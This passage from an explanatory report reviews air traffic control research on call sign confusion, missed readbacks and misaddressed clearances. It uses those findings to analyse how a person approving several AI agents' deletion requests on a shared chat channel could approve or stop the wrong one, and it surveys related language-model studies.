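Call sign mismatches were often corrected without anyone checking them. At the towers, the pilot asked a direct question, such as "Was that for Airline 123?", or made a direct statement in only 26% of the corrected cases, and the controller did so in 3%. In the rest, one of them adopted the other's version. Usually the controller did this, which is risky because a controller who adopts whatever call sign comes back will also adopt that of an aircraft that has taken someone else's clearance.

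Only one of these mismatches led an aircraft to accept another's clearance. Flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were both on final approach to the same runway. The controller cleared flight 218, which was closer, to land, but flight 1018 accepted the clearance. Either flight 218 didn't answer or another transmission blocked its reply. It landed safely, and flight 1018 later reported that it was on final approach. In the other cases, the right aircraft answered, and no other aircraft on the frequency had the mistaken call sign.

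When a name was wrong, controllers could still use other cues, such as where each aircraft was, the pilot's voice and whether the reply made sense for that flight. Cardosi describes a controller who told a flight numbered 1471 to change frequency but named the wrong airline. The pilot replied "1471, good day", leaving out the airline, and the controller knew from the voice that the intended crew had answered.

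Pilots used context in the same way. In the 2003–2004 recordings, controllers got a call sign wrong 87 times. The intended aircraft answered anyway in 58 of these cases, probably because the instruction fit what its crew was doing. In 11 cases nobody answered and the controller transmitted again, and in 6, a pilot asked who the message was for.

An approval channel offers fewer of these cues. Two agents running on the same language model may word their requests almost identically. Ruth can't see which snapshot each agent is about to delete unless the software displays it. If she types the wrong label, there may be little else to show which request she meant.

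Mismatches became rarer as pilots gave their call signs more fully. Prinzo and colleagues found them in 0.3% of replies, compared with 0.8% in the 1996 approach study. The fuller call signs may have caused the drop, as one would expect, but the comparison can't prove it because the two studies drew partly on different facilities.

### Clearances taken by the wrong aircraft

Most mismatches involve two names for one aircraft. Actual cross-talk is much rarer. The en route study found one case in addition to its 29 mismatches, and the tower study found only one, the landing clearance that flight 1018 accepted. Prinzo and colleagues report that the 1996 approach study counted seven cases, and they found four in their own recordings.

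That makes 13 cases in about 195 hours, or one every 15 hours on a frequency. The four samples contain 33,577 messages, so about one message in 2,600 was affected. With so few cases the estimate is rough. If they occurred independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 9 hours to one every 28. Eleven of the 13 came from approach control, which had one about every nine hours.

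The four cases from 2003 and 2004 show how these errors happen:

- Two aircraft of the same airline were approaching an airport, and both crews were waiting for an instruction to switch to the tower's frequency. The wrong one took it.
- Two departing aircraft of the same airline were waiting for a similar instruction. The wrong crew took it and changed frequency before the controller could stop them.
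- Flights 283 and 253, from different airlines, checked in one after the other. The controller gave 283 an altitude, 253 acknowledged it, and the controller corrected the error at once.
- A controller told one aircraft to change frequency and then, before its pilot could reply, gave an instruction to a second aircraft. The first pilot read back the second aircraft's instruction. The controller again noticed immediately.

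The call signs in the last case were not similar, so distinct names alone would not have prevented it. The second message followed the first too closely for an answer to arrive in between, much as Agent B's request arrived one second before Ruth's reply. In all four cases, however, the pilot gave a full or abbreviated call sign, so the controller could tell who was actually answering.

The second case also shows a limit of hearback, because the instruction took the crew off the only channel on which the controller could correct them. An agent that closes its chat session as soon as it reads a yes also can't be reached with a correction.

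Pilots who were unsure often asked. In the same 52 hours, they requested confirmation that a message was for them 22 times and twice asked whom a message was for. That is six questions for each of the four wrong acceptances the researchers found. Four may be too low, because the study also links 16 readback errors to pilots' expectations and associates these errors with pilots reading back another aircraft's message.

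At one error in 2,600 messages, a channel that handled one approval a minute around the clock would have a wrong match about every 43 hours. Chat would probably have more errors, because that rate comes from trained people who follow a set procedure. Unlike Ruth, whose "yes, go ahead" didn't name anyone, the pilots in the later study gave all or part of their call sign in 92% of replies.

### How the length of a message matters

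On en route frequencies, pilots had much more trouble with transmissions that contained many items. Cardosi counted each piece of information the pilot had to remember as one item, so "turn left heading 090" contained two. Pilots made a readback error or asked for a repeat on 1 to 3% of clearances with one to four items, and on 8% of those with five or more. These longer clearances made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the readback errors.

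Readback errors seem to increase with the number of items in a clearance by more than the extra chances for a mistake would explain. Pilots made readback errors on 0.4% of clearances with a single item. If every item carried that risk independently, a clearance with five would go wrong about 2% of the time. The observed rate for five or more was about 4%, not counting requests for repeats. Memory may be the reason, since a pilot has to remember all the items at once before repeating them. But only six or seven of the errors were on clearances with five or more items, so the comparison is only suggestive.

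The link between message length and errors is less consistent in the other recordings. In the 1996 approach study, the error rate rose from 0.7% of readbacks for messages with one item to 3.6% for five, then fell to 0.7% for six and 1.7% for seven or more. Messages with at least four items still accounted for about half of all errors but only about a quarter of readbacks. At the towers, length made little difference. Pilots read back all or part of 80% of messages with nine or more items, and the researchers found no errors in those readbacks.

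Cardosi offers several explanations for the tower result. Pilots near an airport expect to be called, and they can predict much of a long message from standard procedures and from what they hear the controller tell others. Pilots who know the airport can also remember a series of taxiways as one route. Counting the items in a message therefore overstates the difficulty of routine messages and understates the difficulty of surprising ones.

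Prinzo and colleagues found the steepest rise, under their strict scoring. Pilots made errors in 3.8% of replies to messages about one topic (such as altitude or speed), 6.1% for two topics, 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four. The rise appeared only among arriving aircraft, whose crews are busy preparing to land. Part of it must come from the scoring, because a longer message gives a pilot more words to leave out. Across all messages, the correlation between complexity and errors was only about 0.2, so complexity explains little of the variation between replies.

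Absolute thresholds from one study can't be applied to another, because the researchers counted items differently. "Heading 250" was one item in the en route study but two in the approach study, since a pilot might mistake the number for a speed. In one such mix-up, an approach controller told a crew to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back 310 for the speed and 210 for the heading, and the controller missed the error.

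The same can happen when an agent bundles several decisions into one request. If Agent A asks whether to delete one snapshot and keep another, Ruth may remember both names and still swap them. Laboratory tests support keeping messages short, and all four Volpe studies recommend that controllers do so. But splitting one long request into several short ones leaves more requests pending, which makes it more likely that a bare "yes" could answer more than one of them.

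### What the tapes leave out

A recording contains what people said but not why they said it. A tower controller once told a crew to change to runway 16 left, and the pilot read back a landing clearance for 16 right. The pilot had probably been expecting 16 right, but only the pilot could confirm that. A researcher also can't tell from the tape how busy the crew was, or whether the controller was looking at another aircraft when the readback came.

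There were so few errors that even the factors researchers could hear were hard to assess. In 97 cases at the towers, a pilot made a readback error or asked for a repeat. Similar call signs were on the frequency in 12% of these cases, but Cardosi judged that they contributed significantly to only one communication error. The Volpe studies did not count how often similar call signs shared a frequency without causing trouble, so they cannot show whether similar call signs raise the risk.

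The recordings do not reveal every error. The Volpe researchers worked with separate hours from single frequencies and did not follow flights from one frequency to the next. If a crew misunderstood an instruction, answered "roger" and then switched to another controller, the consequences would appear on a different tape. If a controller says the wrong altitude and the pilot reads it back exactly, an analyst who compares the two transmissions finds no error.

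## What incident reports show about clearances taken by the wrong aircraft

Researchers have used incident reports to find out why crews take clearances meant for others. In these reports, pilots and controllers describe what they heard, what they expected to hear and what they were doing at the time. The reports cover far more cases than the 13 found on the tapes, but people file them mostly when something has gone wrong, so they can't show how often crews take the wrong clearance.

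### Four collections of reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and controllers. *Addressee Errors in ATC Communications* (Monan, 1983) examined 2,025 reports of faulty radio communication that the system received between June 1978 and May 1982. Of these, 462 involved a call sign problem, in which a controller used the wrong call sign, a crew obeyed a clearance for another aircraft, or a crew missed a call. Similar call signs contributed to 250 of the 462.

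In a 1998 analysis, Cardosi and colleagues started with 504 reports from the same system, covering July 1991 to May 1996, and kept the 386 that clearly described a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. In 68 of these, the wrong aircraft had accepted a clearance, and reporters cited similar call signs in 54% of those 68.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Call Sign Confusion Evaluation Safety Study* (2000), known as ACCESS, used reports of call sign confusion in British airspace that the authority requested from airlines and controllers throughout 1997. These included cases where they had only seen a risk of confusion. Of the 482 reports, 217 described actual confusion. In two-thirds of all the reports, the flights involved shared an airline. Only three reports involved a loss of the required distance between aircraft, and in another 69 a crew or controller departed from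 normal procedures.

The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR carried out the European study for EUROCONTROL. Wever, van Es and Verbeek (2006), in *Air-Ground Communication Safety Study*, analysed 535 occurrences from 12 airlines and 10 air traffic control organisations. Similar call signs were a factor in 33% of them, and changes of radio frequency, the next most common factor, in 12%. The wrong aircraft accepted a clearance in 6% of the occurrences.

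| Collection | Reports analysed | What the researchers included | Share involving similar call signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monan, US, 1978–82 | 462 | Problems with call signs | 54% |
| Cardosi and colleagues, US, 1991–96 | 386 | Misunderstandings not caused by equipment | 15% |
| Civil Aviation Authority, UK, 1997 | 482 | Actual or possible call sign confusion | Nearly all, by design |
| Wever and colleagues, Europe, 2004–05 | 535 | Any communication problem, including radio faults | 33% |

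The percentages in the last column reflect what each group set out to collect, so they don't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

### How a crew comes to take the wrong clearance

In many of Monan's cases, another transmission covered the start of a message, so the crew heard only part of the call sign and had to decide whether the message was for them. Most decided that it was. These crews had usually been expecting such an instruction because, for example, they had asked for a higher altitude or were on the runway waiting for a take-off clearance. Crews that had just received a clearance tended to make the opposite mistake and ignore a message that was meant for them. One crew with permission to climb to 31,000 feet heard a garbled call sign and an instruction to stay at 25,000 feet, and ignored it. As the aircraft passed 26,500 feet, the controller asked whether the crew had received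 its new clearance.

The radio traffic that hid the call sign often also kept pilots from asking whom the clearance was for. One crew couldn't get through and began to climb anyway. Other crews decided among themselves. Cardosi and colleagues describe pilots who acknowledged a message without repeating it even though one of them doubted what the other had heard, and they comment that any readback is better than a vote in the cockpit. Two pilots who heard the same garbled message while waiting for the same clearance are not independent witnesses. A second copy of Agent B would not be an independent witness either if Agent B asked it whether Ruth's yes was meant for them.

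Shortened names make the decision harder. Pilots and controllers told Monan that people routinely dropped the airline's name or the aircraft type, especially when the frequency was busy. In 128 of the 482 British reports, the flights had identical numbers. In 118 of those 128, the flights belonged to different airlines, so only the airline's name distinguished them.

A letter missing from a call sign can confuse more than one controller. Wever and colleagues describe a pilot of flight 412E who left out the E on the first call, while a flight 412 was also active, and later accepted a clearance meant for flight 410. The pilot noticed the mistake and reported it, but the controller still believed the aircraft was flight 412 and sent it to a colleague who was expecting 412. The pilot left out the E again when calling the new controller.

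Airlines numbered flights consecutively, so an outbound flight and a return flight, such as 60 and 61, could meet near the same airport. One regional airline numbered its extra flights 801A, 801B and 801C, and a controller complained that the pilots forgot which letter was theirs. Crews flying several trips a day sometimes kept using the number of their previous flight. In 59 of the British reports, the call signs contained the same characters in a different order, and in 51 of those, both flights belonged to the same airline.

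Noticing a similar callsign does not always prevent a crew from taking the wrong clearance. The crew of a flight that Monan calls Archer 678 heard Great Archer 678 on the same frequency and discussed what might go wrong. Soon afterwards they thought they heard permission to cross an active runway, and they hurried because another aircraft was about to land. They were halfway across when the controller told them the clearance had not been for them.

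Controllers' warnings about similar call signs might help, but the reports are weak evidence that they do. Of the 56 reports involving similar call signs in the 1998 analysis, only one mentioned that the controller had warned the crews. Cardosi and colleagues take this as a sign that warnings work. It could equally mean that controllers seldom gave them, and the reports don't count the flights on which a controller gave a warning and no incident followed.

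### Corrections that crews miss

Seventeen per cent of Monan's incidents, 78 in all, involved a change to an earlier clearance that the crew didn't hear or acknowledge. In the air, the controller had typically cleared a crew to climb or descend and then told it to stop at an intermediate altitude. On the ground, the controller had cleared a crew to taxi to its runway and then told it to stop before crossing another runway. Controllers suspected pilots listened less carefully once they had the clearance they were expecting. Pilots said they had been starting engines or that other transmissions must have blocked the call. In each case the controller also failed to notice the missing acknowledgement.

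This is a particular risk for agents, because many programs stop waiting for messages as soon as they have an answer. Suppose Ruth approves Agent A's request to delete a snapshot and writes ten seconds later, "wait, keep that one until Friday". If Agent A has already begun its next step, it may not read her message until the snapshot is gone. Agent A would have correctly matched her approval to its request, and its silence would look the same as when it is busy working.

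Busy controllers also gave instructions to several aircraft in one unbroken transmission. One pilot counted 12 aircraft in a single message, and others described controllers talking for up to 45 seconds at a time. Pilots said they listen for their own call sign and largely ignore a transmission that begins with another. They may miss their call sign if it comes in the middle, and they have no gap in which to read the instruction back. Cardosi and colleagues add that pilots find it harder to remember their own instructions when they hear other aircraft's instructions just before or after them.

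Pilots complained about these strings more often than researchers could link them to an error. Strings accounted for 3% of the errors involving a missing readback in the 1998 analysis, and Wever and colleagues found them in about 1% of the occurrences they studied. They may account for a larger share of errors on the busiest frequencies, since nearly all the complaints Monan reported came from those frequencies.

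### When the controller misses it too

A wrong answer usually becomes an incident only if the controller fails to notice it. Monan called this combination a double failure. In one report, a controller was handling two light aircraft that Monan called One Two Charley and Two One Charley, both on the same frequency. The controller cleared One Two Charley to descend but left out the type of aircraft, which would have distinguished the two. Two One Charley accepted the clearance as well and started down towards mountains. The controller didn't notice the extra answer.

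The controller discovered the error only when the radar display showed Two One Charley at 14,500 feet, in an area where the minimum altitude was about 16,000. The controller checked the altitude with the pilot, ordered an immediate climb and asked about the flying conditions. The pilot was flying on instruments. The controller was sure that the aircraft would have hit the mountains within another minute or two.

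In 42% of the reports in which a pilot had wrongly acknowledged a call sign, the reporter noted that the controller had missed the mistake. This figure doesn't show how often controllers miss such errors, because some reporters may not have mentioned the controller's part, and when a controller corrected an error at once, there was usually nothing to report. The tapes are a better guide to that rate, and on them controllers corrected about two-thirds of readback errors.

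A figure from the European study needs the same caution. Wever and colleagues reported that controllers failed to detect 11 of 15 incorrect readbacks, but Darby (2006) points out in *Close Calls* that all 15 came from a category for errors the controller had not corrected. The reports on the other four did not state whether the controller had noticed.

When the wrong crew answers a message and the controller doesn't notice, the two mistakes often share a cause. A call sign similar enough to fool the crew also makes its readback sound right to the controller, and a crowded frequency makes it harder for both to hear. If the wrong crew answered one message in 2,600, as on the tapes, and controllers missed a third of those answers, one message in 7,800 would go wrong unnoticed. That calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, so the true rate could be higher. Ruth could make the same mistake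 as the controller by reading orders-prod-0412 in Agent B's restatement as orders-stage-0412, the name she expects.

Crews tended to trust readbacks as a check more than they should have. Monan (1988), in *Human Factors in Aviation Operations*, studied another 417 incidents, excluding call sign mix-ups, in which people had misheard or mishandled the numbers in a clearance. Pilots repeatedly wrote that they had read the clearance back, heard no objection and gone ahead. Controllers often learned only from the tape that they had missed a wrong readback. One pilot suspected that most controllers wouldn't object even if he read back an unrelated number, such as his social security number.

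Monan's earlier study suggests a reason for this. Controllers in heavy traffic seemed to be watching the radar to see whether each aircraft did the right thing, instead of listening to its readback. This catches mistakes only after the aircraft has begun to carry them out. It also makes the controller depend on the radar, which was an inadequate check in 8% of the call sign incidents. SKYbrary describes such a case over eastern Myanmar in May 2017. An Airbus A330 crew answered a call for another aircraft, the controller didn't notice, and the A330 descended to the altitude of an A319 coming the other way. By then the A330 had disappeared from the controller's radar. Controllers across the Chinese border saw the conflict and turned the A319 away.

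### A wrong answer that nobody acted on

A near miss in the British collection shows that an answer from the wrong aircraft can cause harm even if that aircraft takes no further action. On 3 March 1997, traffic was light and a trainee controller, with an instructor alongside, was handling three aircraft on their way to Gatwick. Their call signs ended in 38JB, 24GB and 25FB.

The trainee told 38JB to turn towards a point called HOLLY and descend to about 8,000 feet. The pilot of 24GB read the instruction back, and neither controller noticed. The pilot of 38JB didn't realise the call was for him and kept flying straight ahead at 11,000 feet. The pilot of 24GB didn't follow the instruction either.

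Assuming that 38JB was about to turn and descend, the trainee then sent 25FB towards HOLLY as well, which put it on a course across 38JB's path. About half a minute after the wrong readback, the trainee cleared 24GB to descend to 12,000 feet. Its pilot hesitated but didn't ask why the new altitude was higher than the 8,000 feet he had just acknowledged, a question that might have exposed the mistake.

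When the trainee saw the conflict and told 38JB to descend and turn, both 38JB and 25FB replied. The instructor took over and ordered 25FB to stop descending, but 24GB answered and asked who the call was for. The instructor repeated the order and then told 25FB to climb. The two aircraft came within 1.28 nautical miles of each other, with 500 feet between them vertically.

The panel that reviewed the incident didn't find the three call signs strikingly similar and had seen closer matches. It concluded that one person's error seems to confuse others into making their own. Most members also thought that the trainee's plan would have been unsound even if 38JB had obeyed, so the wrong readback was a major contributing factor but not the only cause.

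The danger arose because the trainee relied on an action that no aircraft was taking. The same could happen in the snapshot channel. Suppose Ruth asks Agent A to copy some records out of a snapshot, and Agent B replies "done" about a job of its own. Ruth takes this as Agent A's reply and lets Agent C delete the snapshot. The records are lost, even though Agent B deleted nothing and stayed within its permissions.

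### When the controller makes the mistake

A pilot can accurately read back a clearance that the controller issued by mistake. If a controller means to clear an aircraft to 10,000 feet but says 11,000, a careful pilot will read back 11,000, which gives the controller a chance to notice the slip. Cardosi and colleagues call the failure to notice it a type II hearback error, and they also include a few cases in which a pilot announced an action that should have alarmed the controller. They counted 73 of these errors, 18% of all the communication errors in their reports, and about a third of the 73 led to a loss of the required distance between aircraft.

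In one case a controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50, and in another a right turn instead of a left. Some controllers gave the right instruction to the wrong aircraft. One cleared an aircraft to 14,000 feet when the clearance was meant for another, and then entered that altitude in the first aircraft's data on the radar display. Anyone who later compared the aircraft's altitude with the display would have missed the error because the two matched.

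These errors are hard to catch because the readback matches what the controller said, so the controller has to compare the readback with the original plan. Cardosi and colleagues therefore recommend checking readbacks against the written notes on each flight instead of relying on memory, although the check works only if the notes are right.

Ruth makes the same kind of error when she clicks the button under the wrong request. Agent B's announcement that it is about to delete orders-prod-0412 would then match her click, so the announcement helps only if she compares it with the request she meant to approve.

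The reports don't show how common this kind of error is. Wever and colleagues used almost the same definition and found six cases among 535, about 1%. The percentage is low partly because their collection included many lost contacts and radio faults. Controllers also have to notice an error before they can report it, so some cases may be missing.

Sometimes the controller gets the aircraft's name wrong. The Dutch Safety Board's *Loss of separation following go-around* (2020) describes an incident at Amsterdam Schiphol on the evening of 29 March 2018. A Boeing 737-700 was about to land on one runway while a Boeing 737-800 prepared to take off from another. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 208728* identifies them as KLM flight 1080 and Transavia flight 5193. The runways' directions converged, so an aircraft that broke off its landing and climbed away could meet one that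 had just taken off.

The controller had already cleared the Transavia flight for take-off when the KLM crew announced that it was breaking off its landing. The controller tried to stop the take-off but used the wrong flight number. The Transavia crew didn't respond to the order and took off. The controller then told both crews to turn away from each other, and they did so immediately, having seen the danger themselves. The aircraft came within about half a nautical mile of each other, separated vertically by 300 feet.

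Urgency seems to make such slips more likely. In one of Monan's reports, a controller's radar display froze for 80 seconds and came back showing two airliners flying towards each other at the same altitude. In the excitement, the controller mixed up the call signs and ordered a third aircraft to descend immediately. The two airliners passed each other at the same altitude.

A permission that carries the wrong name may lead the wrong party to act, while a misaddressed stop order fails to stop the party it was meant for. If Ruth sees that Agent B is about to delete the production snapshot and types "Agent A, stop", Agent A halts and Agent B continues, and she may not have time to correct the order.

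The Dutch board mainly blamed the procedure. Normally a controller at Schiphol had to confirm that the first aircraft had landed before clearing the second for take-off, but an exception allowed an earlier clearance under certain conditions. The board recommended abolishing the exception. Under the normal rule, the Transavia flight would still have been waiting for its clearance, and nobody would have needed to stop it within seconds.

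### Why similar call signs are more prominent in reports than on tapes

Similar call signs were the most commonly cited cause in the 1998 analysis, but they seem much less important in the recordings. Cardosi and colleagues found similar call signs in at most 6% of the recorded miscommunications. Even the 12% in Cardosi's tower study is a small share.

The gap is partly because the 6% is a share of all miscommunications, most of which involved the right aircraft and the wrong content, while the 54% is a share of cases in which the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance. The wrong-aircraft cases on the tapes are more like those in the reports. In four of the five described earlier, the two flights had similar numbers or belonged to the same airline. Similar names can therefore explain few radio errors overall but much of the cross-talk.

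The fairer comparison is between the 6% on the tapes and the 15% of all 386 reports that cited similar call signs. Selective reporting could account for this difference. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, 60 of them involving similar call signs, and that people are 2.8 times as likely to report those 60. For every 940 reports of other errors there would then be

60 × 2.8 = 168

reports involving similar call signs, which is 15% of the total. This doesn't prove that selective reporting is the explanation, but it shows that a fairly modest preference would be enough.

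Such a preference is likely because most errors are corrected within seconds and nobody reports them, whereas the consequences are harder to overlook when the wrong aircraft climbs or descends. Errors about altitude show the same pattern. On the tapes, pilots were less likely to misread altitudes than other information, yet altitudes made up 47% of the uncorrected readback errors in the reports. Similar names are also easy to blame afterwards, whereas a pilot may not realise that tiredness or expectation played a part.

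Some collections include reports of similar call signs that caused no harm. In the European study, at least 103 of the 175 reports citing similar call signs listed no consequence. Crews had sometimes noticed two similar call signs on the frequency and reported them out of concern. Such reports can help an airline that wants to renumber its flights, but they can't be used to work out how often similar call signs lead to an error.

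### What voluntary reports cannot show

The number of reports depends on people's willingness to file them. In the British study, controllers alone filed 435 reports, flight crews alone filed 44, and only three incidents came from both. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. Controllers reported three of the 47 incidents that crews reported, or about 6%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 438 would imply a total of

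438 × 47 / 3 ≈ 6,900,

about 14 times the number in the collection. This is a very rough figure. It rests on an overlap of only three, and it assumes that crews and controllers notice the same incidents and decide independently whether to report them. Controllers can see two similar names on a display before any crew is aware of a problem, so the true total may be much lower. Still, the small overlap supports the Civil Aviation Authority's own view that many incidents went unreported.

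A survey in the European study supports this. Of the 344 pilots and controllers surveyed, about a fifth reported trouble with similar call signs once a week, and about 40% reported it once a month. People with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to answer, and many of the pilots flew long-haul routes outside Europe. But even a much lower rate would produce far more than 175 incidents a year.

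Repeated problems are especially easy to undercount. The Civil Aviation Authority found that the same pairs of call signs repeatedly caused confusion, but people mostly reported them once because they thought further reports were unnecessary. The people who filed reports described 32 cases as regular problems. The authority knew of only one in which the airline had acted, although it had no routine way of finding out whether airlines did so.

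Raw totals can also mislead about which airline is more prone to confusion. British Airways had by far the most reports of confusion between its own flights, with 79, followed by easyJet with 21. But British Airways also flew far more. Counting each time an airline's flight was involved in a report, British Airways had one involvement per 1,201 flights and easyJet had one per 276. These rates still depend on where and when each airline flew, and on how readily the controllers there filed reports.

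The reporter's job also affects the account. Crews filed 332 of the 417 reports in Monan's second study, and their most common complaint was that controllers didn't listen to readbacks. In the first study, many controllers complained that pilots didn't pay attention. NASA's system doesn't routinely verify either side's account. It also removes the real call signs to protect the people involved, so later researchers can't measure how similar the call signs were.

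Incident reports miss cases in which the wrong aircraft takes a clearance and nobody notices, as can happen when the instruction suits both flights. Similarly, if an agent deletes a snapshot after acting on an approval meant for someone else, the error may go unnoticed until somebody needs the snapshot.

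## Controlled tests of people and language models

An experimenter can hold the traffic steady, change one thing and count the errors, whereas an incident report can't show how the same controller would have done without the similar call signs. None of the tests below had participants answering agents on a shared approval channel, so some results apply to written approvals better than other results do.

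### Similar call signs in simulators

In *Correlation of similar call-signs aircraft and human error in ATC*, Moon, Choi and Kim (2010) tested 52 South Korean controllers on a radar simulator. Traffic stayed at 20 aircraft per 15 minutes while the cases of similar call signs rose from one to three. Controllers let an average of 0.66 faulty readbacks pass unchallenged with one case, 0.83 with two and 0.96 with three.

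The controllers didn't use wrong call signs significantly more often when more of the call signs were similar. The average stayed between 0.08 and 0.15. Similar names seem to have weakened the hearback more than they confused the controllers' own speech. If the same holds in the snapshot channel, Ruth may address the right agent and still fail to notice when the wrong one restates its action.

The evidence is moderate. Moon and colleagues counted 20 kinds of error, and only six increased significantly, including failing to respond to warnings promptly or at all. The simulator introduced the similar call signs in stages, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Every run included some similar call signs, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more of them, not of having some instead of none.

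MITRE, an American research organisation, varied the form of the name. Kerns, Penhallegon and Benson (2009), in *Multiple Pilot Evaluation of Third Party Flight Identification Communication Format Alternatives*, put 20 professional pilots in simulated cockpits, in groups of two or three on one frequency. Each pilot had to find another aircraft on a display in order to follow it. The controller pointed out that aircraft in one of three ways:

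- by position alone, such as "10 o'clock, 10 miles", after which the pilot replied with its call sign;
- by its full call sign, such as "Delta 3533";
- by a rough direction and a shortened name, such as "10 o'clock, Flight 520".

The researchers counted how often a pilot named the wrong aircraft or answered a call meant for someone else, and whether anyone corrected the mistake. Pilots and controllers corrected 60% of errors when the controller gave only a position, 50% with the full call sign and 13% with the shortened name. The difference between the first two rates isn't significant, but the drop to 13% is, even though the comparison is based on only about 39 errors. A likely reason for the drop is that a shortened name such as "Flight 520" leaves out the airline, which a listener could have used to notice the mistake.

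Even so, more pilots rated the shortened name "especially suitable" than gave that rating to either alternative. In two earlier MITRE simulations, the format that most participants preferred also produced the most errors. Asking people which labels they like may therefore lead a team to choose bad ones for its agents' requests.

Controllers had worried that mentioning another aircraft's call sign would prompt its crew to answer. In chat, Agent B might likewise answer if Ruth writes "Agent A, go ahead once Agent B has finished". Kerns and colleagues found no significant increase in answers from the wrong crew, but there were too few errors to rule one out. Their error analysis also had to combine runs that used ordinary call signs with runs that used similar ones, so the experiment can't show whether similar names made such answers more likely.

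The first MITRE simulation is more useful for written approvals. Pilots replied faster and made fewer errors when the controller's opening call included the other aircraft's call sign, and they did better still when a direction came before the call sign. Pilots can check the two pieces of information against each other, as a reader of Ruth's answer could check a label against the word "staging".

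Designers can also try to predict which names people will mix up. Cox and Vinagre (2004), in *Modelling of confusions in aircraft call signs*, built a model that compares the phonemes, or basic speech sounds, of two call signs and estimates the chance that a listener hears one as the other. It uses a table of how often listeners mistake each phoneme for another at a given level of noise. For example, if people in noise heard "five" as "nine" 10% of the time and as "six" 1% of the time, they would mistake flight 152 for 192 ten times as often as for 162. Hamming distance would treat both pairs as equally safe, because it only counts differing positions and each pair differs by one digit.

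Cox and Vinagre compared the model with real confusions and found that it correctly predicted which part of a three-word phrase people would get wrong. They still wanted listening tests before anyone used it to design call signs. A chat channel could use the same method with a table of characters that look alike on a screen, such as the digit 0 and the letter O, instead of ones that sound alike, such as B and D. Typing errors would need a separate table, based on which keys people hit by mistake.

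### Speaking faster

Cardosi and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Bürki-Cohen in which the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of the instructions led to a readback error or a request for a repeat, and at 210 words a minute (a newsreader speaks at about 180), 12% did. They learned of the result through a personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests.

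Pilots have to hold a spoken clearance in memory, which is harder when it is delivered quickly and, on en route frequencies, seemed to be harder when it was long. The kind of information also matters. In MITRE's first simulation, pilots had trouble remembering everything when the controller spelled out another aircraft's call sign letter by letter.

Ruth can read a request at her own pace and go back to it, so the 12% has no direct counterpart in text. But if new messages push the request off her screen before she answers, she has to rely on memory, as a pilot does, or scroll back and risk stopping at the wrong snapshot.

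### Untangling busy chat logs

The closest tests on text are of conversation disentanglement, in which a person or program separates a mixed chat log into its conversations, usually by deciding which earlier message each new one answers. Kummerfeld and colleagues' collection of hand-linked messages remains a standard test. Their small neural network found the right link about 72% of the time.

Language models did badly at first. The survey *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a specialised program, built around a graph of how messages relate, that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 performed far worse than older methods in the first experiments. Takada and Mori later improved how they presented the chat to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then substantially outperformed those methods.

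*APO-DD* automates that kind of improvement. A language model reads each message along with the 50 before it and decides whether the message starts a new conversation or continues an existing one. A second model reviews the mistakes and rewrites either the instructions or the code that lays out the chat. With Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, the best score on 5,000 test messages was 68.7, compared with 57.5 for the best hand-refined prompt. Each score is an average of seven measures of how closely the recovered conversations match the hand-sorted ones, not the percentage of messages placed correctly.

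Changing the layout raised the score in all four versions of the task the researchers tried, but changing only the instructions did not always help. Even the best version recovered fewer conversations exactly, message for message, than several specialised programs. However, results from a model of this size are a poor guide to what the largest models of late 2026 can do.

Takada and colleagues also measured how far replies are from the messages they answer. In 47,500 messages from the same collection, 90% of replies came within 11 messages, 95% within 17 and 99% within 49. One in a thousand came more than 241 messages later. If an approval channel were as busy, an agent that could see only the last ten messages would not see the original message for about one reply in ten. It might then match the reply to a different request it could see.

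With only a few pending requests, a program has fewer possible matches for an approval than for a message in this test's crowded help channel. But a help message usually shares words with the one it answers, and a bare "yes" shares none. Average scores for ordinary chat probably overstate how accurately a program would match a bare acknowledgement to its request when several are open.

### Telling whom a message addresses

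An agent that can tell whether a message is meant for it may not need to separate every conversation in the channel. Most tests of this ability use recorded conversations, and their scores can overstate how well a model does. In additional results, Lobandi and colleagues report that the best models named the addressee correctly in 55 to 56% of utterances, but always answering "the group" would have been right 47% of the time. A small program that used only turn-taking, gaze and wording reached 54.5%, about the same as a 27-billion-parameter language model.

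Training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 labelled utterances raised its accuracy by 7.4 points, which was only enough to match the larger model without this training.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an even narrower margin. In recorded three-person conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the right addressee 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for always giving the most common answer. The paper also notes that models are less accurate at working out who plays which part in a conversation when researchers replace the participants' names with anonymous labels. This matters for approval channels because an agent often receives everyone's messages under the single role "user".

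Clear wording helps models identify whom a message is for. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly identified the addressee of a question that the speaker had explicitly directed at one person. In two other examples, GPT-4o answered that the speaker was addressing nobody in particular, although the message was for one participant. An agent that made this mistake with Ruth's yes would keep waiting, which is usually safer than acting on an approval meant for another agent.

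The percentages don't apply to approvals, because people in meetings often speak to everyone, whereas an approval nearly always answers one request. The comparison with a simple rule is still relevant. If 95% of the approvals in a test come straight after the requests they answer, a program that always picks the latest request would score 95% and still give Ruth's yes to Agent B. A useful test needs many cases in which another request arrives between the original one and its answer.

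### Software that compares a readback with its clearance

Several groups have built programs that flag mismatches between a pilot's readback and the controller's clearance. Similar software could check whether an agent's next action matches the approval it cites.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 written pairs of clearances and readbacks. The researchers had introduced an error, such as a wrong altitude or a missing item, in 700 pairs. The other 300 readbacks were correct, though some contained filler words or numbers in an unusual format. Without extra training, six models judged 71 to 79% of the readbacks correctly. A program that called every readback wrong would have scored 70%. Rules and worked examples in the prompt raised the best result to 90%, and three small models scored between 93 and 95% after training on a separate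 set of 2,853 examples.

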